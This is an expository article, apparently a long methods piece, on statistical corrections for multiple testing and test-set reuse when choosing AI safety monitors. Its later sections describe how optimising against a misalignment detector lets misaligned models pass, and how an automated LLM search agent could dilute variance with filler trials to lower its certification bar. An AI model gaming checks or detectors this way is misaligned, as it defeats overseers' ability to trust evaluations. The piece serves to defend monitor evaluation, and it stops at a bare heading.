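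If the team used 400 fresh attacks, it would not need to correct for multiple testing. If the monitors again disagreed on 60 attacks, the winner would have to catch 37 of them (a measured lead of 3.5 points), compared with 43 (6.5 points) on the attacks used for the search. A design with a true lead of 4.8 points would pass the fresh test about four times in five.

Harvey and Liu (2015) point out in *Backtesting* that holding data back leaves less for both the search and the final test. A researcher with less data to search misses strategies that really work, and a smaller final test can't separate the good strategies from the lucky ones. Harvey and Liu tentatively suggest requiring a strategy to pass both kinds of test: a lenient first test (p below 0.2) followed by a held-out test, and separately a corrected test on all the data.

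A paired test on attacks does not check the false-alarm rates, so the team should run the same test on the benign transcripts. The coin-toss calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. If they come from templates, the team can count the templates on which each monitor did better and test those counts instead.

### Any false claim, or the share of false claims

Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests is equivalent to the Bonferroni correction used earlier for alarm thresholds. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim, at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

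Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer claims. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests M, the next by M − 1 and so on, and accepts claims until a result exceeds 5%. The multiplier can shrink because, if the claims accepted so far are all true, fewer tests remain that could produce a false one. Holm's method doesn't help the invented winner, because the winner's p-value is the smallest of the 50 and is still multiplied by 50.

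The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. The team again sorts the p-values and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × 5% / M. It accepts that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related.

Harvey and Liu illustrate the corrections with six p-values from trading strategies, which could equally come from six monitor designs. The table shows the corrected values, which the analyst compares with 0.05. The last column gives the results of applying the standard Benjamini-Hochberg formula to their p-values.

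| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

Five of the six strategies pass without a correction, four under Benjamini-Hochberg, two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. Harvey and Liu use a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides each significance threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M for M tests, or 2.45 for six. The same four strategies pass, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0496 against a cutoff of 0.05.

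They recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false, in finance and reserve the family-wise rate for cases where one mistake is catastrophic, such as a failed part on a space mission. A monitor developer needs both at different stages. When a team screens 50 designs to choose which deserve more work, a few false leads only waste some time, so the false discovery rate is appropriate. When it claims that a particular monitor is better than the one in use, an error could weaken a real defence, so the family-wise rate is the safer choice. The false discovery rate applies to the whole list of accepted designs and doesn't limit the chance that a claim about one design picked from the list is false.

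A team does not need to correct for multiple testing if it makes a claim only when every test passes. To claim that its monitor beats the baseline on all 20 attack families, for example, it can test each family at the 5% level and require all 20 tests to pass. If the claim is false, the monitor fails to beat the baseline on at least one family, and the team would make the claim only if that family's test gave a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The team does need a correction to make the much weaker claim that the monitor beats the baseline on at least one family.

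### Sharpe ratio haircuts and a t-statistic of 3

Investors often cut a backtest's Sharpe ratio in half to allow for the search that produced it. Harvey and Liu instead calculate the haircut, which is the percentage by which correcting for multiple tests lowers the ratio. They multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of returns to get a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error), find the p-value, correct it for the number of tests, and convert the corrected p-value back into a Sharpe ratio.

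For example, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. Correcting for 200 independent tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of about 60%.

The haircut depends heavily on the original Sharpe ratio. In Harvey and Liu's calculations, it is almost always above 50% for ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for ratios above 1.0. Cutting every ratio in half therefore discounts mediocre strategies too little and excellent ones too much.

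The same calculation works for a monitor's lead over its baseline. With 50 trials and 60 disagreements, the hypothetical winner's six-point lead shrinks to about 2.9 points, while a ten-point lead would shrink only to about 8.6. Each reduced lead would be as convincing in a single planned test as the original lead is after 50 trials. To estimate the winner's true lead, which this calculation doesn't do, the team should use shrinkage or resampling.

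Harvey and Liu also use the correction to set a hurdle for new strategies. With 300 tests, 20 years of monthly data and an annual volatility of 10%, the average monthly return needed for significance rises from 0.365% to 0.616%, and the t-statistic needed rises from 1.96 to about 3.3. Harvey, Liu and Zhu reasoned similarly when they proposed a t-statistic hurdle of about 3 for new factors, which are characteristics meant to explain why some shares earn more than others. They counted at least 316 factors that researchers had already tested. According to Bailey and colleagues, Harvey, Liu and Zhu also concluded that most claimed findings of this kind are probably false.

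Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, are less sure that such corrections suit finance, though they still consider them informative. They ask whether an analyst should correct for tests that others ran on the same data set, and how anyone can know whether earlier work on that data influenced a new idea. Harvey and Liu think researchers may have tried thousands of factors that they never published, so the number of tests is also uncertain.

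A field-wide hurdle for monitors would have the same problem on any public benchmark, because nobody knows how many designs other teams have scored on it. A team with private attacks can count its own trials and correct for those. In either case, there is no special reason to use a fixed hurdle of 3 for monitors. The winner in the invented example has a t-statistic of about 3.1, which clears that hurdle but fails a Bonferroni correction for 50 trials.

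### Using the correlation between designs

The Bonferroni and Holm methods are valid under any pattern of dependence between tests because they allow for the worst one. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2003) uses the case of identical p-values to show how conservative this can make them. Testing fifty copies of one monitor amounts to a single test, so the usual 5% threshold would be correct, but Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.1% or less.

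Comparisons with a shared baseline are correlated even if no two designs are copies, because if the baseline was unlucky on these 400 attacks, all 50 designs look better than they are. Suppose every design is exactly as good as the baseline, and any two monitors, including the baseline, disagree on about 60 attacks. Any two designs' leads over the baseline then have a correlation of 0.5. The probability that luck would produce a lead as convincing as the winner's is about 0.037, compared with 0.067 under Bonferroni, so the invented winner now passes the 5% standard.

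A team doesn't have to assume a value for the correlation. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test that takes it from the data. A monitor team would apply the Reality Check like this:

1. Make a table with one row per attack and one column per design. Enter +1 if only the design caught the attack, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 if they agreed.
2. Average each column to get the design's lead, and note the largest lead.
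3. Draw 400 rows at random, allowing repeats, and average each column again.
4. Subtract each design's lead in the full table from its lead in the drawn rows, and note the largest difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference is at least as big as the winner's actual lead.

The subtraction in step 4 simulates the case where no design beats the baseline. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between designs, as in the bootstrap that estimates luck. White draws blocks of consecutive days because neighbouring days in a market are related, just as attacks from the same template are.

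White tried the Reality Check on 3,654 models for predicting daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, one for every choice of three indicators out of 29. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when tested by itself, and the Reality Check raised it to 0.367. A Bonferroni correction would have given the maximum value of 1, because it doesn't account for how similar the models were.

The test can also run alongside a search. The team fixes the random draws at the start, and for each new design it updates only the largest lead so far and the largest difference so far in each draw. White notes that researchers in different places could extend one another's searches this way without sharing their models. However, stopping the search as soon as the p-value falls below 5% makes a false claim more likely. With 50 independent designs that are no better than a fixed standard, the chance of a false claim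 would be about 21%. The team should therefore decide in advance how many designs to try before testing.

#### Leaving out hopeless designs

Step 4 treats a very poor design as if it were as good as the baseline, so every failed experiment makes the test harder for the winner to pass. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) credits Hansen with showing in 2005 that this can make White's test very conservative. The problem applies to monitor searches because they usually include some poor designs.

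Hansen's test of superior predictive ability changes White's test in two ways. It divides each lead by its standard error, and in step 4 it subtracts nothing from designs that are clearly worse than the baseline, so their leads in the drawn rows stay low and almost never produce the largest difference. A design is clearly worse if it trails the baseline by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of examples. For 400 attacks, that is about 1.9 standard errors. If 30 of the 50 invented designs trailed by more than that, the winner's p-value would drop from about 0.037 to 0.019. *Profitability of simple stationary technical trading rules with high-frequency data* (2017) uses Hansen's test because it detects real advantages more often than White's in most circumstances.

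#### Finding every design that beats the baseline

White's test judges only the best design. A team that wants to combine several monitors, or publish a table of all those that beat the baseline, needs to know which of the others pass too. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method answers this with the same table:

1. Run steps 3 and 4 of the Reality Check at least 1,000 times, and find the value that the largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
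2. Accept every design whose actual lead is above that value.
3. Remove the accepted designs from the table, find the new 5% value for the remaining columns, and accept any design whose lead is above it.
4. Continue until no further design passes.

The critical value usually falls as the method removes columns from the table, so the method can accept designs that a single step would miss. Romano and Wolf prove that, with enough data, the probability of accepting any design that doesn't beat the baseline stays at or below 5%. In Koshiyama and Firoozye's summary of the method, the significance level gets stricter at each step, whereas Romano and Wolf keep it at 5% throughout, so developers should check which version their software uses.

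Romano and Wolf also recommend dividing each lead by its standard error. A small variant of the baseline might disagree with it on 20 attacks, while a new architecture disagrees on 200. If neither is really better than the baseline, the standard errors of their leads are about 1.1 and 3.5 points. Without the division, the new architecture's noise largely sets the critical value for both, which makes a real improvement in the small variant hard to detect.

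All these tests need results from every design the team tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that in machine learning the number of designs is often hidden or effectively infinite, because each result influences what the researcher tries next. A trial ledger records the designs the team scored, but not those it would have tried after different results.

### Rerunning the search under the null

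A null distribution shows the scores a team could get by luck if there were nothing to find. To build it correctly, the team has to repeat every step where luck could have affected the result, including training and selection.

Suppose a team searches every layer of a language model and claims that one of them contains a signal of deception. It can test the claim by shuffling the honest and deceptive labels, retraining a probe on every layer, choosing the best layer by its usual rule and recording the score. It repeats this a thousand times and compares the real score with the recorded ones. The test would not account for luck in choosing the layer if the team shuffled the labels only for the layer it had already chosen, or for luck in training the probe if it kept the original one.

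*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compares two tests for probes that look for signs that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations with nothing to find, a bootstrap at the 5% level that resampled the questions but kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the setting. A permutation test at the same level that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%. Braun ran only 40 to 60 simulations per setting, so even 8.7% isn't clearly above 5%. The reason for refitting is sound, but these figures are weak evidence about how much it matters.

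The same paper also reports a result from real models. Braun's method subtracts an estimated baseline from the probe's results, and the original test treated that estimate as exact. When Braun allowed for the estimate's uncertainty, the paper's only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A null distribution therefore has to include the noise in any correction estimated from data, as well as the noise in the probe.

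Refitting thousands of probes can be slow, but Braun found a shortcut for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. Ridge regression's predictions depend linearly on the labels, so most of the calculation is the same for every shuffle. With 1,000 questions in each of the two groups, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after 6.5 seconds of setup. Refitting from scratch for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

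Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested their full procedure for probing social bias by replacing the model's activations with random noise and counting how often it still reported a detection. They repeated this 1,000 times for most settings. The procedure cross-validated each probe with five random seeds. When they treated the five results as independent, the false-positive rate was 22% to 32% instead of the intended 5%, and 37% in a setting where they deliberately included duplicated examples. The seeds only divided the same data differently, so they added far less information than five new samples would have.

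Treating the five seeds as one result reduced the false-positive rate to between 6.7% and 11% (again excluding the setting with duplicates). The rate was still too high because cross-validated probes share training data, so their scores varied 17% to 31% more than the standard formula predicts. Hai and Li therefore widened the null distribution by 40%, and the rate fell to between 1.7% and 4.1%.

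They also measured the effect of running 24 tests, one for each combination of six models and four kinds of bias. Without the wider null distribution, the chance of at least one false detection was 83% to 95%. The wider distribution and a Bonferroni correction together reduced it to 3% or less. Neither would have been enough by itself. Even with a correct 5% false-positive rate, 24 independent tests would have a 71% chance of at least one false detection.

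Despite the advice to refit, White's theory allows the Reality Check to resample forecasts without re-estimating the models when the effect of estimation error is limited, for example because the test period is short relative to the data used for fitting. The theory also allows a researcher to fit the models once on separate data and draw conclusions about those fitted models. The invented team trained its 50 designs on a separate training set, so it can resample the validation attacks without retraining, as long as it picks the largest lead again in every draw. It would need to retrain if its scores came from cross-validation, or if it wanted to claim that an architecture does better in general and not just in the one version it trained.

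### The probability of backtest overfitting

A team may also want to know whether its way of choosing designs works at all. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Bailey and colleagues, measures how often the design that looks best on one half of the data falls below the median design on the other half. Koshiyama and Firoozye describe the procedure for estimating it, called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. For monitors, it works as follows:

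1. Score every design on every example, and divide the examples into an even number of equal blocks.
2. List every way of putting half the blocks into a selection half and the rest into a test half. Four blocks give 6 splits, eight give 70 and sixteen give 12,870.
3. In each split, find the design with the highest score on the selection half.
4. Rank that design against all the others on the test half.
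5. Divide the number of splits in which it ranks below the median by the total number of splits.

Financial analysts use periods of time as blocks, and a monitor team can use attack families instead. In a smaller version of the invented example, the team tests four designs on 100 attacks from each of four families. The table shows how many attacks each design catches at the same false-alarm rate.

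| Design | Direct requests | Role-play | Long documents | Multi-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 87 | 62 | 63 | 304 |
| B | 74 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 298 |
| C | 70 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 296 |
| D | 82 | 63 | 60 | 75 | 280 |

Design A has the highest total, so it would win an ordinary comparison. The next table lists the six splits, with 200 attacks in each half.

| Selection half | Best design there | Attacks it catches in the test half | Its rank in the test half |
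|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, role-play | A (179) | 125 | 4th |
| Direct requests, long documents | A (154) | 150 | 1st |
| Direct requests, multi-turn | D (157) | 123 | 4th |
| Role-play, long documents | B (151) | 147 | 3rd |
| Role-play, multi-turn | A (150) | 154 | 1st |
| Long documents, multi-turn | C (154) | 142 | 4th |

With four designs, third and fourth place are below the median. The chosen design ranks third or fourth in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. Sun and Lyuu describe a related criterion based on the chosen design's expected rank in the other half. Here its average rank is 2.8, slightly worse than the middle rank of 2.5.

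The procedure also shows how much performance drops between selection and testing. The chosen designs catch an average of 78.8% of attacks in the selection halves and 70.1% in the test halves. A design picked at random from the four would catch 73.6% on average, so in this example picking the top scorer on two families is worse than picking at random. Design A is very good at catching direct requests and role-play, so a team that had collected only those two families would have picked it and then done badly on the others.

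Using attack families as blocks tests whether a choice made on some families carries over to others. If the team assigned attacks to blocks at random, both halves would contain a similar mix of families, and the PBO would mainly reflect sampling luck. It makes sense to calculate both, because a high PBO with families and a low one with random blocks would suggest that the designs specialise and that the team should collect more kinds of attack before choosing. But if the training set includes attacks from all four families, even the PBO with families doesn't measure how the monitor would handle an entirely new kind of attack. To measure that, the team would have to retrain each design without the families in the test half.

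#### What a high or low PBO leaves open

The PBO is a measure of the selection procedure and depends only on ranks, so it doesn't show how large the winner's advantage is. If all 50 designs were equally good and caught 90% of attacks while the baseline caught 70%, the PBO would be around 50%, even though any of the designs would be a large improvement. Harvey and Liu make the same point about trading factors that all work. Their method can accept the weakest factor, but that factor will rarely do well on a measure that compares it with the stronger ones. Conversely, a team with a huge test set could have a PBO near zero because one design consistently beats the others by 0.2 percentage points, even if the baseline beats them all.

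Including poor designs can also make the PBO look better. If the invented team added four broken monitors that caught nothing, the chosen design would never rank below fourth out of eight, and the PBO would fall from 67% to zero even though the real candidates hadn't changed. A team should therefore leave out failed runs like these, as it would when measuring the spread of scores, and report which designs it included. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the PBO is high. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* argues that scores of this kind are only as useful as the decision rule that uses them.

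The PBO can be less precise than the number of splits suggests. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticise the method because the same blocks appear in many test halves, which makes the results highly correlated. The six splits in the example are three ways of dividing the families, each used in both directions. Sixteen blocks produce 12,870 splits but still contain only 400 attacks, so treating the splits as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty in the PBO. With only four families, a PBO of 67% is a reason to look at the results for each family, but it is too imprecise to serve as a pass mark.

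## Reusing a test set and letting AI agents run the search

A correction for 50 trials treats the team as having listed all 50 designs before scoring any, but developers usually score a probe, look at what it missed and build the next one in response. AI agents can now do this quickly and cheaply. In Gençay's trading experiments, a language model proposed and tested 100 strategies in 28 to 80 minutes, for about $2 to $7. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and keep those that score well, has searched for monitor probes in a similar way.

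### How feedback makes later trials depend on earlier scores

If a team uses scores on its 400 attacks to decide what to build next, the new design partly reflects chance features of that sample. Its score on those attacks therefore tends to be too high, even if the team never compares it with another design.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer has 200 attack transcripts and 200 benign ones, and makes 400 monitors that flag transcripts at random. The developer scores them all, keeps those with an accuracy above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each remaining monitor beats chance slightly on these transcripts, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined monitor will be right on about 71% of the 400 transcripts, but on only half of any new ones.

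Deflation would not catch this. The best of 400 random monitors would have an accuracy of about 57%, so a developer who reported all 401 trials would compare 71% with that benchmark and conclude that the monitor works. For k designs fixed in advance and n examples, the amount by which luck inflates the best score grows roughly as √(log k / n). When later designs depend on earlier scores, it can grow much faster, as √(k / n).

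Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels. The analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though its true accuracy was 50%. A probe developer makes the same mistake by choosing which activations to keep using validation transcripts, then scoring the finished probe on the same transcripts.

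### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The team can do whatever it likes with its training data, but it can reach the held-out data only through a program that works as follows:

1. The team sets a tolerance, such as four percentage points, and a budget of corrections.
2. For each design the team submits, the program computes one score on the training data and one on the held-out data.
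3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training score.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as the training score holds up on the held-out transcripts, the team learns nothing else about them. The noise added to the results comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing results that hardly depend on any single record. Later designs therefore can't adapt much to particular held-out transcripts.

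Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true score until the budget runs out. The number of designs can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of failed checks must grow more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, treats this cap on failures as a limitation. In the simulation with random features, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the features did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

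The proof requires far more data than monitor teams have. If the invented team wanted answers accurate to within five points for 50 designs, with 95% confidence, the theorem would require about five million attacks, even for a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the values in the proof for direct use, and chose looser settings for their simulation.

A probe with thousands of weights may catch every training attack. Its training score would then nearly always differ from its held-out score, and each submission would use up budget. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so a monitor team could use the validation score and keep a second set of attacks that can be accessed only through the program.

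Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a design catches at least 75% of the held-out attacks, and stops after a set number of failures. This limits how many different sequences of answers the team could see. Fifty yes-or-no answers have about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, but only about 20,900 are possible if the program stops after three failures. By a standard worst-case bound, a score on 400 attacks could be 22 points too high after 50 unrestricted answers, 14 points too high with the three-failure limit, and six points too high for one design fixed in advance.

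### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions and shows entrants their scores on part of the test data. The organiser sets a minimum step, such as two percentage points. If a new entry beats the entrant's best released score by more than that step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score. This stops entrants from learning anything from small changes in the score, which are mostly noise.

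The guarantee covers only the best score so far. For k submissions and n examples, the error in that score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). No method can do better than about √(log k / n), even if the entrants fix all their submissions in advance. Like the proof for SparseValidate, this proof counts possible histories. With a step of two points, the released score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries there are.

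The Ladder helps most in very long searches. To guarantee an error of at most ten points over 10,000 submissions, its proof requires about 51,000 attacks, while a similar proof for a program that releases every exact score requires about eight million. For 50 submissions, both proofs require tens of thousands of attacks, so neither offers a useful guarantee to a team with 400.

A second version of the Ladder doesn't require the team to choose a step. It releases a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference between the two entries. In the invented example, where two monitors disagree on 60 of the 400 attacks, one standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. After a score of 280, the team would see a new score only when a design caught at least 288. This test is lenient, because a design no better than the old one would pass about 15% of the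 time, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic.

They tested this version against their own majority-vote attack, using 4,000 labels. Exact scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed no larger than expected from picking the best of the same number of random entries. They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions. Two of the top ten entries changed position in the final ranking, and three did in the public one. This shows that the Ladder did little damage to the rankings, but it doesn't show that the Ladder protected them, because entrants had barely overfitted in that competition.

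Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder that matter for monitors. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Ten AI agents, each with its own Ladder, would therefore need about ten times as many attacks as one agent. A team can avoid this increase by sending all its agents' submissions through a single Ladder.

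### Why reuse often does little harm

The worst cases seem to be rare in ordinary research. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

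The best models lost less accuracy than the weaker ones, which is evidence that reuse didn't cause the drop. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had more chances to adapt to the old test sets. Each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder. It is reassuring for monitor developers that a decade of reuse did little visible damage, but worrying that a small, unintended difference in how the researchers collected the images lowered accuracy by more than ten points on ImageNet.

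Kaggle provides a broader test, because each entry is scored on a public part of the test data during the competition and its score on a private part is revealed afterward. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, and even among the top entries the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, also finds that the two scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

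One reason is that people tend to build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance affects the scores of similar models in much the same way, so more of them can be tested on the same test set. By a standard calculation, about 257,000 fixed models can be tested on 50,000 images before any score is likely to be off by more than a percentage point, and accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

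The winner and baseline in the invented example also agree on 85% of attacks, compared with about 60% if their errors were independent, so similarity should help monitor teams too. But the size and structure of these teams' data are a concern, because Roelofs and colleagues found their exceptions where the test data was small or oddly divided. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. The example's 400 attacks from 20 templates are closer to those cases than to ImageNet. The 2019 studies also examined searches run mainly by people, who submit fewer designs than an automated search can and usually have reasons for trying them.

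### Choosing with a detector and training against it

A finished monitor can become the test that a search optimises against. Suppose a company has a detector for misaligned AI models, which have goals their developers didn't intend. The company could train a model to pass the detector, or train models as usual and discard those that fail. Some alignment researchers argue that the second use is much safer and illustrate this with a simple calculation.

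Suppose that only 10% of a company's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that the detector is right 90% of the time about aligned and misaligned models alike. If the company picks ideas at random until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developer adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training process, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, nearly every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Training changes misaligned models until the detector misses them, while random selection doesn't change the detector's error rate.

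The argument holds for random selection, but few real searches are random. Developers use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first model that passes. If this feedback raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to about 17%. A strong enough search could therefore find misaligned models that get past the detector, even if developers never train against it.

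If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. The ideas may also tend to succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less than calculated.

Experience in machine learning still supports the distinction. A developer can quite easily make a classifier memorise its training data, but would need an enormous number of adjustments to fit a large validation set equally well. The Kaggle and ImageNet results are consistent with this pattern, but they don't show how many attempts a particular detector can withstand. A company that selects models this way should therefore count its attempts and keep a second detector that it doesn't use in the search.

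### Loops in which a model improves its own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested automated search directly, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction (greedy acceptance). It reused that set for up to 20 rounds. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

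The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), recognising what bank customers want (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). None involved safety monitoring. The main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each version of the loop. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before it began. They drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

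The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the average reported gain from loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, but the true change was a loss of 0.6 points, indistinguishable from no change.

A larger selection set sometimes produced better instructions as well as less inflated scores. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. The larger set made no clear difference on GSM8K, where none of the loops improved much.

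The researchers also tested GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions by having a language model analyze its failures. The table shows the results with 16 validation items. In the last two rows, GEPA started from a program it had already improved.

| Task and starting point | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, basic program | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, basic program | 18.8 | 1.2 |
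| GSM8K, basic program | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, improved program | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, improved program | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The last two rows are most relevant to a team refining a monitor that already works. In those rows, there was little real improvement left to find, so nearly all of the reported gain was luck.

#### Stricter acceptance rules

The researchers tried three stricter rules for accepting new versions, with 16 items, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The first required a version chosen on half of the selection set to be confirmed on the other half. Its held-out gains were on average 1.6 points lower than with greedy acceptance. The second used a form of shrinkage with settings from a pilot study and ended 2.1 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance.

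The third rule, an exact McNemar test at the 5% level, clearly did worse on TREC, by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. This is because, with so few items, a new version passes only if it gets at least five more items right than the old one, a lead of 31 percentage points, so the test rejects most real improvements along with the false ones.

Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks when a loop reuses its selection set, because the current instruction's score is usually partly luck and every new version has to beat it. The paper calls this possible effect lock-in. Its results are consistent with lock-in but don't establish that it is the cause.

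#### A small audit set

The researchers got a better estimate of the gain by scoring the first instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score its candidates.

An error of 5.7 points is still large. If a monitor and its baseline disagree on 15% of attacks, as in the invented example, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.8 points when measured on 64 unused attacks. That many attacks are enough to expose a false gain of 20 points but not to confirm a real gain of six. The closest counterpart to these loops is a search for the best wording of a monitor's prompt. Such a search should inflate scores for the same reason, but the amount will depend on the attacks, how many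 versions of the prompt are tried and how much those versions differ.

### Deflation inside an automated search

Gençay tried another way to make the results of an automated search more reliable. Researchers normally apply deflation after a search has finished, but Gençay built it into the search. After every trial, the program recalculated the deflation benchmark, √V × K(N), using the variance V of the scores so far and the number of trials N. A new strategy had to beat both the previous best and this benchmark. At the end, the program checked the best strategy again against the final benchmark and reported "no certifiable discovery" if it failed.

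#### How mediocre trials can lower the bar

Putting the bar inside the search creates a loophole, which Gençay calls variance dilution. A mediocre trial increases N, which raises K(N), but it also brings down the variance. The variance has the larger effect. To a first approximation, adding one trial with exactly the average score changes the logarithm of the bar by

−(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N),

which is negative whenever there are at least three trials. An agent could therefore help its best strategy pass by adding dull variations of earlier ones.

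The second invented monitor search, in which the winner only just met a bar of about 76%, shows how this would work. Suppose an agent adds 50 designs that all score the search's average of 68%. The standard deviation drops from 3.5 to about 2.5 points, while K(N) rises only from 2.28 to 2.53, so the bar falls to about 74.2%. The winner now clears the bar by almost two points, although there is no new evidence about how well it works.

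One defence is a variance floor, a minimum value for V that the researcher sets before the search. Gençay took this value from the ledgers of earlier searches. In the invented search, a floor based on individual noise of 2 points would not help, because the spread after dilution is still larger than that. Another defence is a bar that never falls, even if the variance does. It would stay at 76% there.

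Neither defence is perfect. A floor only limits how far the bar can drop. If the bar never falls, an unusual design might raise it permanently, so an agent that already has a promising candidate has a reason to submit safe filler instead of exploring. Gençay also rejects exact duplicates before testing them.

In one experiment, Gençay told the language model where the bar stood. When the bar could fall, 69% of the model's strategies were near-copies of earlier ones. The share was 64% when the bar could not fall and 65% when the model saw only the ordinary results. These differences are in the direction expected from the theory, but they are small, and each figure comes from only three searches.

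#### What the bar changed

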